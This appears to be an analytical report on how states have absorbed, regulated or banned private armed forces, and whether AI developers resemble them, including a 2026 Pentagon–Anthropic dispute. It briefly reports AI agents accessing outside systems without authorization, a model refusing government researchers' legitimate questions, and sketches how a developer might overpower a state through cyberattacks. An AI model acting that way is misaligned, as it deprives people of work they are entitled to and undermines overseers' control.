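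AFP's *In C.Africa, Russia's Wagner Group muscles in on daily life* describes Wagner as still expanding. Russian-run businesses were making beer and vodka and undercutting the French-owned brewery. A government minister confirmed that Africa Corps had arrived, but said its staff were there "with the others" and that Wagner's people generally guided them.

allAfrica's *How Russia Lost the Ability to Leave the Central African Republic* (2026) argues that the operation has become a system that pays for itself and no longer needs regular decisions from Moscow. The first half of this is well supported. The second is less certain, because Russia has kept pressing for a transfer without, as far as anyone has reported, using force or cutting supplies to get one. Moscow may be unable to take over, or it may have decided that an arrangement that costs it so little is not worth a fight.

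The state therefore gained more of Wagner's military organization than of its business:

| | What passed to the state | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Fighters** | Men who joined the ministry, Africa Corps or other state-backed units | Those who went home, and several hundred or more in the Central African Republic |
| **Heavy weapons** | The equipment handed over in July 2023 | Arms and cargo aircraft still in Wagner's hands in Africa |
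| **Operations** | Mali and Burkina Faso | Most of the work in the Central African Republic |
| **Income** | Reported mining and gold deals in Mali | The Ndassima mine and the drinks business |
| **Local influence** | Official relations between defence ministries | Wagner's ties to Touadéra and his officials |

### Was a Wagner fighter a mercenary?

The best-known legal definition of a mercenary is in Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A person must meet all six of its conditions to count as a mercenary. A mercenary has no right to the status of a combatant or prisoner of war, so the country that captures him can prosecute him simply for fighting. The article does not itself make being a mercenary a crime.

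The table applies the conditions to a Russian who fought for Wagner in Ukraine and to an American who guarded diplomats in Iraq, as Blackwater's men did:

| Condition | Russian Wagner fighter in Ukraine | American guard in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recruited him specially to fight in an armed conflict | Met | Doubtful: the job was protection |
| He takes a direct part in the hostilities | Met | Usually not, though some gun battles could count |
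| His main motive is private gain, and a party to the conflict promises him much more than its own soldiers of similar rank and role | Possible for a volunteer, doubtful for a convict who wanted a pardon | Pay probably high enough, motive hard to prove |
| He is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory it controls | **Not met**: Russia is a party | **Not met**: the United States was a party |
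| He is not a member of a party's armed forces | Disputed | Met |
| He is not a soldier whom a country outside the conflict has sent on official duty | Met | Met |

Neither man is a mercenary, because nationality alone excludes both. The Wagner fighter may also fail the fifth condition, because the protocol counts any organized armed group under a command responsible to a party as part of that party's forces. Wagner may therefore have belonged to Russia's forces, whatever Putin said about its legal status.

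Applying the protocol to Iraq is partly hypothetical, because the United States never ratified it, and it covers wars between states, while many lawyers regard the fighting in Iraq after mid-2004 as an internal conflict. In any case, most of the Pentagon's security contractors there were not Americans. An Iraqi guard would also fail the nationality condition, while a Peruvian who met it would fail the first two conditions if he spent his days checking passes at a gate.

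A 1989 United Nations convention goes further and makes it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries. It covers internal conflicts, and its second definition of a mercenary includes people recruited to overthrow a government. Fewer than forty states have joined, and Russia and the United States have not.

Mali has joined this convention, under which a Russian who fought there for Wagner could qualify as a mercenary. He was neither Malian nor a member of Mali's army, and he was probably paid far more than a Malian soldier. A member of Africa Corps doing the same job might not qualify, because the convention excludes soldiers whom a state outside the conflict sends on official duty. By absorbing Wagner, Russia gave the group's fighters a better legal defence.

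Article 359 of Russia's criminal code bans recruiting, training or financing mercenaries, as well as fighting as one. It excludes citizens of a country taking part in the conflict, so it does not apply to Russians fighting in Ukraine. Prosecutors could have tried to apply it to Wagner's work in Africa, but the authorities tolerated that work for years and eventually charged Prigozhin with mutiny instead.

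### The UN talks on contractors

Because so few contractors legally count as mercenaries, some governments want a separate agreement on private military companies. The UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, a panel of experts, published a draft convention in 2010. The Human Rights Council set up the current group of governments working on the subject in 2017 and extended its mandate in 2020 and 2023, according to ICoCA (2025), which oversees a voluntary code for security companies.

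The governments have not settled whether the international framework they are writing will be binding. Their mandate is to write it "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). That wording keeps opponents of a treaty in the negotiations, but after nine years the group still has only a draft.

The fifth version of the draft would require governments to license and monitor how contractors buy, store, move and sell weapons, including on ships that serve as floating armouries, according to *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law* (Mosidze, 2025). Governments would also have to keep contractors from using weapons that international law prohibits. The draft's list of examples, which includes weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons, is in square brackets because governments have not agreed on it, and several want to delete it.

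Mosidze recommends that the draft instrument include a duty to keep records and an explicit reference to the diversion of weapons. He cites reports that arms supplied to the Central African Republic's forces ended up with Wagner, contrary to assurances about who would use them. Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* also recommends rules on surveillance, because contractors increasingly sell surveillance services. Governments discussed a revised fifth draft at the group's seventh session.

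The Human Rights Council was scheduled to hear the group's report on 16 September 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026; UN Human Rights Council, 2026). If the 2023 extension was for three years, like the one before it, the group also needed a new mandate in 2026 to continue.

Even a binding treaty would rely on governments to enforce it through their own laws. That could work reasonably well for a company whose home government wants to supervise it. It would have done much less to restrain Wagner, because the Russian government was paying the fighters while denying any connection to them.

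## What decides whether a state absorbs, regulates or bans private force?

In the five main cases, the state's response depended less on a private force's strength than on whom the force had endangered and whether the state still needed its work. The two forces that states absorbed, the East India Company's army and most of Wagner, had mutinied. Forces that harmed only foreigners stayed in private ownership, usually under tighter rules.

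| | East India Company | British South Africa Company | American privateers | Blackwater | Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent income** | Indian taxes | Shares, land and mining grants | Captured ships, once a court approved the sale | None: government contracts | Mines in Africa, none in Ukraine |
| **Command** | Governors in India, under ministers from 1784 | The company, until 1896 | Captains, within government instructions | Company staff, on State Department work | Prigozhin |
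| **Public substitute** | Too few royal troops, no civil staff | Border police that the Crown was giving up | A small navy in 1812, a large one by 1900 | Soldiers, but too few | The regular army, later Africa Corps |
| **Danger to the home state** | Debt, unwanted wars, near-loss of northern India | A crisis with the Transvaal and Germany | Disputes with neutral countries | Damage to its war effort in Iraq | Armed revolt inside Russia |
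| **Trigger** | Mutiny of 1857 | Jameson Raid, 1895 | No single event | Nisour Square, 2007 | Quarrel with the defence ministry, then mutiny, 2023 |
| **Delay** | 85 years from first serious regulation | About three months from the raid | 146 years from last use to the 1961 convention | No takeover or ban in 19 years | Nine years from first deployment |
| **Outcome** | Regulation, then absorption | State command, private ownership | Regulation, then disuse | Better records, unsettled liability | Absorption, except in the Central African Republic |

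The delays are not strictly comparable, because they are measured from different kinds of event. But governments moved fast once a crisis came. Britain abolished Company rule fifteen months after the mutiny began. The long delays before such crises look more like toleration than inability to act.

Two of these outcomes are hard to explain. Armed contractors flourished in Iraq a century after states had supposedly stopped buying force. Britain let the East India Company keep its army until 1858, although ministers had held the final say over its use since 1784.

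### Trouble with other governments

Thomson starts with rulers who wanted wealth and power but could not pay for the fleets and armies to get them, so they licensed others to fight. Around 1600 they also began to use what she calls plausible deniability. They took a share of the profits when a venture succeeded but called it a private affair if it caused a conflict.

Any ruler could use private forces, so every ruler was exposed to those of others. Private forces also drew their own governments into unwanted conflicts. Governments began to demand that their neighbours control armed adventurers who set out from their territory. A state that claimed sole control of force at home found it hard to disclaim responsibility for force that left its borders.

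In the 1790s Britain, then at war with France, pressed the United States to stop Americans from fighting for the French. Congress passed a neutrality law in 1794, and most other countries adopted similar laws over the next century. Thomson argues that foreign pressure helped the federal government, which was still weak in the 1790s, claim an authority over its citizens that it would have struggled to win at home.

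She links the timing to two wider changes. European expansion raised the question of who was responsible for violence at sea, where no state ruled. Republican government made citizens the source of a state's authority, and a state could not easily disown the people it claimed to represent.

The South Africa Company fits this theory best, because Britain took command of its police within months of a raid that caused a diplomatic crisis. The theory also explains part of the East India Company's history. France and the Netherlands needed to know whether Britain backed the Company's territorial claims. In 1786 Lord Cornwallis complained that because of the Company's unclear status "many difficulties arise in all negotiations with foreign nations". Parliament declared the Crown sovereign in 1813, and the French and Dutch recognized that sovereignty in agreements the following year.

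But this makes it harder to explain why Britain took over the Company's army only in 1858. Foreign governments had known who answered for the Company since Britain settled the matter with its European rivals forty-four years earlier, so they had little reason to care who employed its soldiers.

Contractors are a more direct problem for Thomson's argument. She wrote in 1994 that states could no longer buy armies on the international market, and she doubted that a rich country could still raise one from poor foreigners. Fifteen years later, nearly all the Pentagon's security contractors in Iraq were foreigners. They were not an army, and the American government still decided what to hire them for. Thomson's claim that states decide how force is used therefore holds up better than her claim that they own it.

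She did predict that governments would have to hide their use of private force, as Russia did with Wagner. She also thought governments could no longer escape responsibility for force by calling it private, but Russia escaped it this way in Syria in 2018.

### Changes in trade

*Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence* (Mabee 2009) argues that Thomson neglects the economy. Under mercantilism, the prevailing economic doctrine of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, governments treated trade as a contest in which one country's gain was another's loss, so capturing a rival's cargo was commercial policy as well as war. Merchants armed their own ships because no navy reliably protected them, and those who could arm them cheaply had an advantage over their competitors.

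Mabee also thinks that Thomson's division between state and private force does not fit this period. Kings regarded their states almost as family property, and privileged merchants held trading monopolies that the government supported through law and diplomacy. The distinction between public and private developed later, along with industrial capitalism.

On his account, private force at sea declined because it became less useful. Navies took over protecting merchant ships, which Britain provided for in a 1707 convoy law, and peaceful trade between empires became worth more than plunder. Merchants gave up their weapons and accepted taxes and regulation in return for protection.

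This explains the suppression of Atlantic piracy after 1713 better than diplomatic pressure does. Britain had tolerated pirates while they mostly robbed Spain and France, and turned on them when they damaged its own trade. The same explanation works less well for privateering, which, as Mabee acknowledges, flourished until the nineteenth century despite the growth of the Royal Navy. Economic change probably reduced what governments stood to lose by giving up private force, while bargaining between them determined when they gave it up.

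With the East India Company, too, political action lagged behind economic change. It had stopped trading by 1833, as British policy moved towards open markets, but Indian taxes funded its army for another twenty-five years.

Economic ideas seem to have helped contractors. Wulf connects their growth to the "lean state", the belief that governments should buy services from private firms wherever markets are cheaper. Brookings' *The Emergence of the Privatized Military Industry* (2016) lists the same turn to privatization as a cause, alongside the security market after the Cold War and changes in warfare. Mabee suggests that modern contractors resemble privateers more than earlier mercenaries, and that advanced capitalism may require an even sharper division between public and private. This is the weakest part of his argument, because anyone who thinks capitalism first helped to end private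 force and later to revive it has to explain what changed in between.

### The norm against mercenaries

In *Mercenaries*, Percy (2007) argues that a moral norm has restricted states' use of private force since the Middle Ages. The norm rests partly on the objection that mercenaries use force outside legitimate control.

The legal definition of a mercenary excludes almost everyone, even though the norm against mercenaries is strong. The usual explanation is that governments did not want an effective law. In an article of the same year, Percy argues that the norm itself caused the problem, because governments wrote a definition that reflected what they found wrong with mercenaries. The definition includes a test of motive, which may express the moral objection well, but motive is very hard to prove in court.

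The norm also helps explain which contractors survived. Petersohn argues in *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force* that governments came to judge companies by the service they sold, condemning offensive combat but accepting defensive work, even in a war zone. The Montreux Document, a 2008 agreement on private military companies, reflects this distinction and had 54 members when he wrote. Blackwater's guards had a defensive job, so governments could treat the Nisour Square killings as misconduct within an acceptable industry.

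Some companies sell combat anyway. Petersohn lists eleven such contracts from 2013 to 2019 and believes these are all the known ones. Wagner had four of them, and the United Arab Emirates was the customer in another four. The smallest involved about ten American veterans, whom the Emirates hired to train its forces and carry out assassinations in Yemen. The largest involved between 5,000 and 10,000 Wagner fighters in Ukraine.

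He uses game theory, the study of how people choose when the result depends on others' choices, to explain why other governments let this happen:

1. Most governments gain from respecting the norm, but a few gain more by hiring fighters.
2. Those few break the norm.
3. The others can punish them, but punishment is costly. Doing nothing is also costly if the public notices.
4. Both groups therefore prefer to avoid attention. The governments that hire fighters keep up an appearance of compliance, and the others do not challenge it.

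The market can persist in this way although no government set out to create it and the norm remains officially in force.

Petersohn cannot observe what governments were thinking, so he checks whether their behaviour matches the theory. But their silence also fits other explanations. In *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm*, Liu and Kinsey find that policymakers were broadly indifferent to mercenaries, and trace the restrictions to other principles, such as neutrality and the right of peoples to govern themselves. In *A Rational-constructivist Explanation for the Evolution and Decline of the Norm against Mercenarism*, Fitzsimmons argues that at the end of the twentieth century some leaders adopted a new norm that made hired force acceptable again.

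Russia long denied its links with Wagner, which gives some support to Petersohn's argument. Concealment is better evidence than silence because a government has less reason to hide something nobody minds. The denial is not conclusive, since it also helped Russia avoid a direct confrontation with the United States.

The norm against mercenaries does little to explain why the Crown took over the East India Company's army in 1858. Britain had tried to recruit soldiers in the United States only a few years earlier, during the Crimean War. The objection to uncontrolled force also applied only weakly to the Company's army, since ministers had held authority over it for decades.

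### Who gains control inside the state?

People who disagree about whether contractors weaken state control may mean different things by "control". Avant (2005) distinguishes three kinds in *Private security and the control of force*. Functional control is about whether a force can effectively defend the state's interests. Political control is, roughly, about who decides on the force's use, and social control is about whether that use respects society's values.

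A contract can strengthen one kind of control over force while weakening another. In Afghanistan and Colombia, contractors let the United States do more, but they also made it easier to get round limits on the use of troops. The American state kept a good deal of control over force, but the officials or legislators who had set the limits lost some of theirs.

Armed contracting probably survived Nisour Square mainly because the executive, which was in the best position to end it, also benefited most from it. Congress could have imposed stricter limits, but it would then have had to accept fewer guards or send more soldiers.

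Avant's reasoning about modern contracting also applies to the East India Company. After 1784 ministers could direct the Company's policy while the Company paid most of the bills and kept most of the appointments. This arrangement suited ministers until the mutiny, because taking over the army would have made them responsible for its costs and open to accusations that they wanted the jobs for their friends.

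Somebody gains from almost any arrangement, so an explanation based on who gains could fit almost any outcome. A better test would compare countries where the executive needs the legislature's consent to send troops with countries where it doesn't. If the argument is right, executives that need consent should rely more on contractors, after allowing for army size and the wars they fight.

### What separates absorption from regulation

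The strength of a private force does not decide how a state treats it. Britain tolerated the East India Company's huge army for decades but took command of the British South Africa Company's small police force within months of the Jameson Raid.

Independent income doesn't predict absorption either. The East India Company and the privateers both had it, but the state absorbed only the Company. Wagner depended on state money in Ukraine and still revolted. Income may still affect how much of a force a state can take over. Wagner has held out longest in the Central African Republic, where it has its own gold.

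A state can absorb a private force without having a substitute ready, because it can keep the same people. Britain retained the Company's officials, and Russia recruited former Wagner commanders. A substitute matters more for a ban. A government with a large navy can do without privateers, but a government that has no substitute and still needs the work must either employ the people itself or leave them in private hands. The United States could not have dismissed its private guards in Iraq in 2007 without finding soldiers to replace them or giving up some of the work.

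Danger to the home state best distinguishes the cases. A revolt led to absorption, and an attack on a neighbouring country cost the South Africa Company its military command. Killings of foreign civilians led to a much weaker response. *PMFs as Ineffective, Unethical Counterinsurgents*, a student journal article, argues that Blackwater's conduct bred distrust and provoked reprisals in Iraq. That harmed the American war effort but did not threaten the government in Washington.

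Even this pattern needs qualification. Russia ordered Wagner's men to sign state contracts before the revolt, so the revolt cannot have caused the first attempt at absorption. The mutinies also differed, since the Company lost control of its soldiers in 1857, while Wagner's head led the 2023 revolt himself. Two cases of absorption are also too few to show that something they have in common was a cause.

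Governments also tended to seek command of a company's forces before ownership of the company. Britain did so in 1784 and 1896, and Russia was already paying Wagner's fighters when it demanded that they sign contracts. A state that can make a company obey has less reason to buy or seize it, particularly if the company pays for the force.

### The cases that nobody remembers

Relying on famous failures such as Blackwater and Wagner can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose 20 of 100 armed companies had independent income, and governments took over 10 of the 100, including 2 of those 20. The risk of takeover was then 10 percent with or without independent income. But if historians wrote about only five of the takeovers and happened to include both companies with independent income, such companies would make up 40 percent of the famous takeovers, twice their share of all armed companies.

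The table has five possible causes: income, command, a substitute, danger and the trigger. Even if each had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and five cases can show at most five of them, so adding detail about the same cases does not solve the problem. The cases also come from only three governments.

Petersohn's list is a better starting point because he tried to include every known combat contract. By his dates, seven of the eleven contracts had ended by 2017, and the four still running in 2019 all involved Wagner. The list suggests that many contracts end on their own, which is easy to miss when the only options seem to be absorbing, regulating or banning. Someone who studied only Wagner might conclude instead that combat companies grow until the state has to deal with them. Petersohn warns that secrecy may have kept a few contracts off the list.

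Companies that obeyed orders and closed quietly would be especially useful for comparison. If many other security firms in Iraq had supervision as weak as Blackwater's but caused no serious trouble, weak supervision would explain less than it seems to from Blackwater's history alone.

Cases of peaceful absorption would weaken the link between mutiny and a state's decision to absorb a private force. Wulf describes how governments gradually brought the independent military entrepreneurs of the Thirty Years' War under state control as they built permanent armies. The French army grew from 30,000 soldiers in 1659 to 350,000 in 1710. If most private commanders entered public service this way, states absorbed private forces more often because the state was growing than because a company had become dangerous.

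Early takeovers are also missing. The London Company, which ran the colony of Virginia, is Thomson's example. Its leaders wanted a freer government there than the king would allow, and its members voted down his candidates for treasurer. The king revoked its patent in 1624, eighteen years after the first charter, and Virginia became a royal province. More cases like this would make the long toleration of the East India Company look unusual.

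Finally, a list of forces that states brought under control leaves out private forces that won. In the 1850s the American adventurer William Walker ruled Nicaragua for eighteen months. According to Thomson, the only step the United States took to remove him was refusing to recognize his government.

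## How closely do AI developers resemble armed companies?

AI developers resemble armed companies in two ways. They own something that governments want and have not built for themselves, and they do not depend on government money. But they have no soldiers. The main dispute so far between a developer and the US military has been about uses the company refused to allow, whereas armed companies usually got into trouble for acting without authorization.

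### Who draws the comparison

The political scientist Allison Stanger has used the phrase "AI Raj" to liken the power of technology companies to colonial rule in India. The historian William Dalrymple, who wrote a history of the East India Company, has remarked that technology firms lack armies. This limits the comparison considerably, because a company without an army can be rich and influential but cannot conquer territory, as the East India Company did in Bengal.

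*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, claims that today's technology giants rival the power of the East India Company in the early nineteenth century, when it "controlled half of global ..." and had an army. The essay concedes that these firms may have less economic or military power, but says their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The trade figure is doubtful, because the Company lost its monopoly of the India trade in 1813. The essay has better evidence on who builds AI, which is that private industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022.

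The most developed recent comparison, in *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), is between the East India companies and SpaceX. The paper mentions AI only as another field where its argument might apply. Reusable rockets pay for themselves only if they fly often. SpaceX created enough demand by launching its own Starlink communications satellites, which accounted for 72 percent of its launches in 2025. SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from under 10 percent in 2014 to nearly 80 percent in 2025.

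On their account, the American government now depends on SpaceX and has little reason to restrain it, because doing so could help China. SpaceX gains what the political economist Susan Strange called structural power, the ability to shape the rules under which others operate. In 2025, when President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts, Elon Musk threatened to retire the company's Dragon capsule, which would have cut the government off from the International Space Station.

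British ministers had the final say over the English East India Company's policy for seventy-four years before they took its army, so Marcuzzi and Terzi overstate the history when they write that governments left the East India companies largely unregulated. They acknowledge that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, but argue that companies can accumulate power there by the same means. This argument is reasonable for market power but less convincing for military power, because the Company paid for its army with Bengal's taxes.

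Marcuzzi and Terzi's evidence suggests that SpaceX is a closer match than an AI developer, at least in how hard it would be to replace, though they do not say so themselves. The Pentagon expected to replace Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, within about seven months.

### Who pays, owns, commands and answers for an AI model?

Anthropic is the best developer to apply the four questions to, because its lawsuits against the Pentagon made many details public.

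Anthropic gets most of its money from private sources, whereas Blackwater depended on government contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In November 2026 the company raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times as much, by listing its shares on the Nasdaq, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No company had raised more in a listing, so investors presumably expect Anthropic's income to keep growing.

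The government has more financial influence over Anthropic than the size of its contract suggests, because many of the company's private customers also sell to the military. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The East India Company was less exposed to such losses because it could force people in Bengal to pay taxes.

Anthropic's shareholders own the company and its models, but the military decides how to use the models it receives. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivering it to the Pentagon. Anthropic also cannot see what military users ask the model to do. Its contract limited military use, but it had no technical means to enforce those limits.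 Anthropic could not give orders to a copy of Claude on a classified network in the way that Prigozhin could order his men to turn towards Moscow.

Military AI therefore belongs with the privateer in Thomson's classification, as privately owned force under state command. The fit is imperfect, because a developer influences a model's behaviour in advance by training it. Leander had a similar worry about contractors who supply a commander with intelligence. Developers also run models themselves, and in 2026 their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) accessed outside computer systems without authorization.

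It is less clear who would answer for harm. If American forces used a model in an attack, a foreign government would hold the United States responsible, as Madison expected foreign governments to do when privateers caused harm. An injured person might also try to sue the developer. Under *Hencely*, a military contractor can be sued if it departed from the government's instructions, but it is hard to say how that rule would apply to a model that did something nobody had told it to do.

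### What developers have that the state lacks

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In a February 2026 meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that it had "exquisite capabilities" while threatening to punish it. He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time the government broke with Anthropic. The government could replace one private supplier with another, but it had no comparable model of its own.

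AI developers come closest to holding weapons in cyber operations. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is particularly good at finding weaknesses in software, and offered it for defensive work. According to news reports cited in the California order, the National Security Agency began using it, although the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a security risk the month before. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

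In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. Developers have a commercial interest in making their products look powerful, so this rating is weaker evidence than an independent test. But OpenAI also said it would limit access to the model's full cyber abilities, which a company would be unlikely to do just for publicity.

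Abilities that can be used to attack computer systems make AI developers resemble armed companies more closely than wealth or influence does. A company can have these abilities without a government contract, but the August 2026 memorandum on cybercrime requires it to get written approval for each operation. The same abilities also help defenders, who can repair a weakness once they know about it.

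### What developers do not have

AI developers have no troops and govern no territory. They also work much closer to the authorities than the East India Company did. The Company's council in Bengal could use sepoys to drive off a sheriff, whereas Anthropic sued when the Pentagon blacklisted it. Anthropic's executives live in the United States, and American officials can enter a data centre there with a court order. Those officials have less power over data centres abroad, though these still fall under some government's jurisdiction.

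Developers also depend on other companies for advanced chips and very large amounts of electricity. A government could stop a data centre without the developer's cooperation by cutting off its power. Dependence on suppliers does not always prevent a revolt, since Wagner relied on the Russian army for ammunition and still marched on Moscow. But Wagner could fight for a while on stored ammunition, whereas a data centre needs constant power to run.

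Another difference is that Britain had no second company in Bengal to hire in place of the East India Company, while several AI developers now sell models with broadly similar abilities. A government that can turn to a rival has less to fear from one company's refusal, though a capability that several companies have may be harder to control.

Finally, AI models are software, which people can copy. When Britain took over the Company's army, it needed the soldiers' cooperation, and some of them protested. A government that obtained a copy of a finished model could use it without its developers' cooperation, though it would need skilled staff to run the model and train its successor. A foreign spy could also copy the model, so a state that seizes one, unlike a state that seizes a warship, cannot be sure that nobody else has it.

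### Can a supplier refuse a military use?

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic's terms already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give way. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military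 could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government's main argument is that elected leaders and their appointees must decide which lawful operations to carry out, and cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that might refuse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses. Michael told the court that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

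Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results:

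| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can pose a risk under the law** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Whether the law requires bad intent** | Yes | No |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish public criticism | Anthropic had refused a contract term |
| **Effect of the steps the Pentagon skipped** | Harmed Anthropic | Harmless |
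| **Result** | Blocked this designation and the wider bans | Upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |

The second column is based on two law-firm summaries, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Washington court ruled two to one, and the dissenting judge thought both laws required bad intent. The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, although they give incompatible accounts of why the Pentagon acted.

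The Pentagon initially warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that, during the litigation, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. The appeals court relied instead on the company's role in training Claude and on possible future updates. It also cited a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The California order describes what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

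A military can reasonably worry that training has built a refusal into a model, since the refusal could lead to deaths and testing might not reveal it. But this could happen with any developer's model, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than the others. Michael also undercut the claim of urgent danger by emailing Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. The government's better reason for choosing a different supplier was the disagreement over the two restrictions. The California judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the government was free to change suppliers but objected to the much broader penalties.

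On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* agrees that the ruling could reach other domestic suppliers whose limits on use conflict with what the government wants. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, and the exclusion remained in force.

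Freedom Bunker reported that Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out weapons development and "battlefield management". The court record lists only the two restrictions that Anthropic insisted on keeping, so his description seems too broad, at least for the contract in dispute.

So far, a supplier can refuse a military use, but it may lose its defense business and some of its other customers. It may also be unable to stop the military from using what it has already delivered. Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

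The nearest historical parallel is the privateer captain who ignored an unprotected convoy. The motives differ, since escort work did not pay, while Anthropic gave up revenue to keep its restrictions. But in both cases the government had to get someone else to do the work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was close to doing so.

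Hegseth's two threats also contradicted each other, as Lin pointed out. A supply chain designation marks a supplier as a danger to be removed, while invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential. He chose the designation when he believed he had other vendors, and it is unclear what he would have done without them.

### Present and decisive capability

The argument for takeover assumes that a developer has, or soon will have, decisive capability. Present evidence falls well short of that. The Pentagon used Claude in a war, but nobody has shown that Claude decided its outcome. A "Critical" cyber rating concerns what a model can do to computer systems, which is only part of what would make it decisive. A developer relying on cyberattacks to defeat a state would have to:

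1. break into enough of the state's military and civilian systems at about the same time;
2. keep them out of action faster than the state's engineers could repair them;
3. succeed even if the defenders had similar models;
4. defeat or deter the forces that could still fight, including ordinary troops.

A model that finds software weaknesses helps mainly with the first step. The second and third steps are contests between attackers and defenders, and defenders can use AI too. Dalrymple's remark about armies is most relevant to the fourth. AI might eventually manage all four steps, perhaps by controlling large numbers of weapons or by some route other than cyberattack, but a high score on the first would not prove that it could.

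Decisive capability would also remove some of the differences between developers and armed companies. A court order works because a company cannot resist the officers who enforce it, and cutting off electricity works because a company cannot defend its power supply. Neither would be reliable against a developer that could overpower the government. Competition would offer less protection if one developer were far ahead of the rest. For now, the Pentagon can replace a developer and courts can enforce orders against one, so the Anthropic dispute is poor evidence of how a government would treat a developer that it could not replace or force to obey a court.

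## Do the precedents support a state takeover of AI developers?

The precedents give some support to the forecast that governments will want to command AI if it becomes a decisive weapon, but much less to the idea that governments must own the companies that build it. By early December 2026 the US government had not taken over any leading AI developer, although it had cut off access to two models at short notice and President Trump had talked about acquiring shares.

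### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's case in *Situational Awareness* comes down to five steps:

1. AI companies will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people.
2. Superintelligence will be a decisive weapon. A lead of a few months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete.
3. Elected governments should command such weapons, because their courts, laws and armies have centuries of practice in checking power.
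4. Officials in Washington will see it this way once the danger is obvious.
5. The state will therefore lead the work, in a programme he calls "The Project".

He adds two practical arguments. The first is that private companies cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing their models without help from the intelligence agencies, which he thinks is enough on its own to make a government project necessary. The second is that regulation would be too slow, because people would have to make life-and-death decisions on ambiguous evidence while the situation changed every week.

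Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He thinks the Project is inevitable but may turn out badly. The third step is a claim about what ought to happen, but the forecast could be right even if that claim is false, as long as officials believe it.

He doesn't expect literal nationalization either, though he thinks it possible. The developers might agree to merge, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, and then deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He admits in a footnote that this would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make parts for American nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

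He expected Washington to become alarmed in about 2026 or 2027 and the Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to say the forecast has failed.

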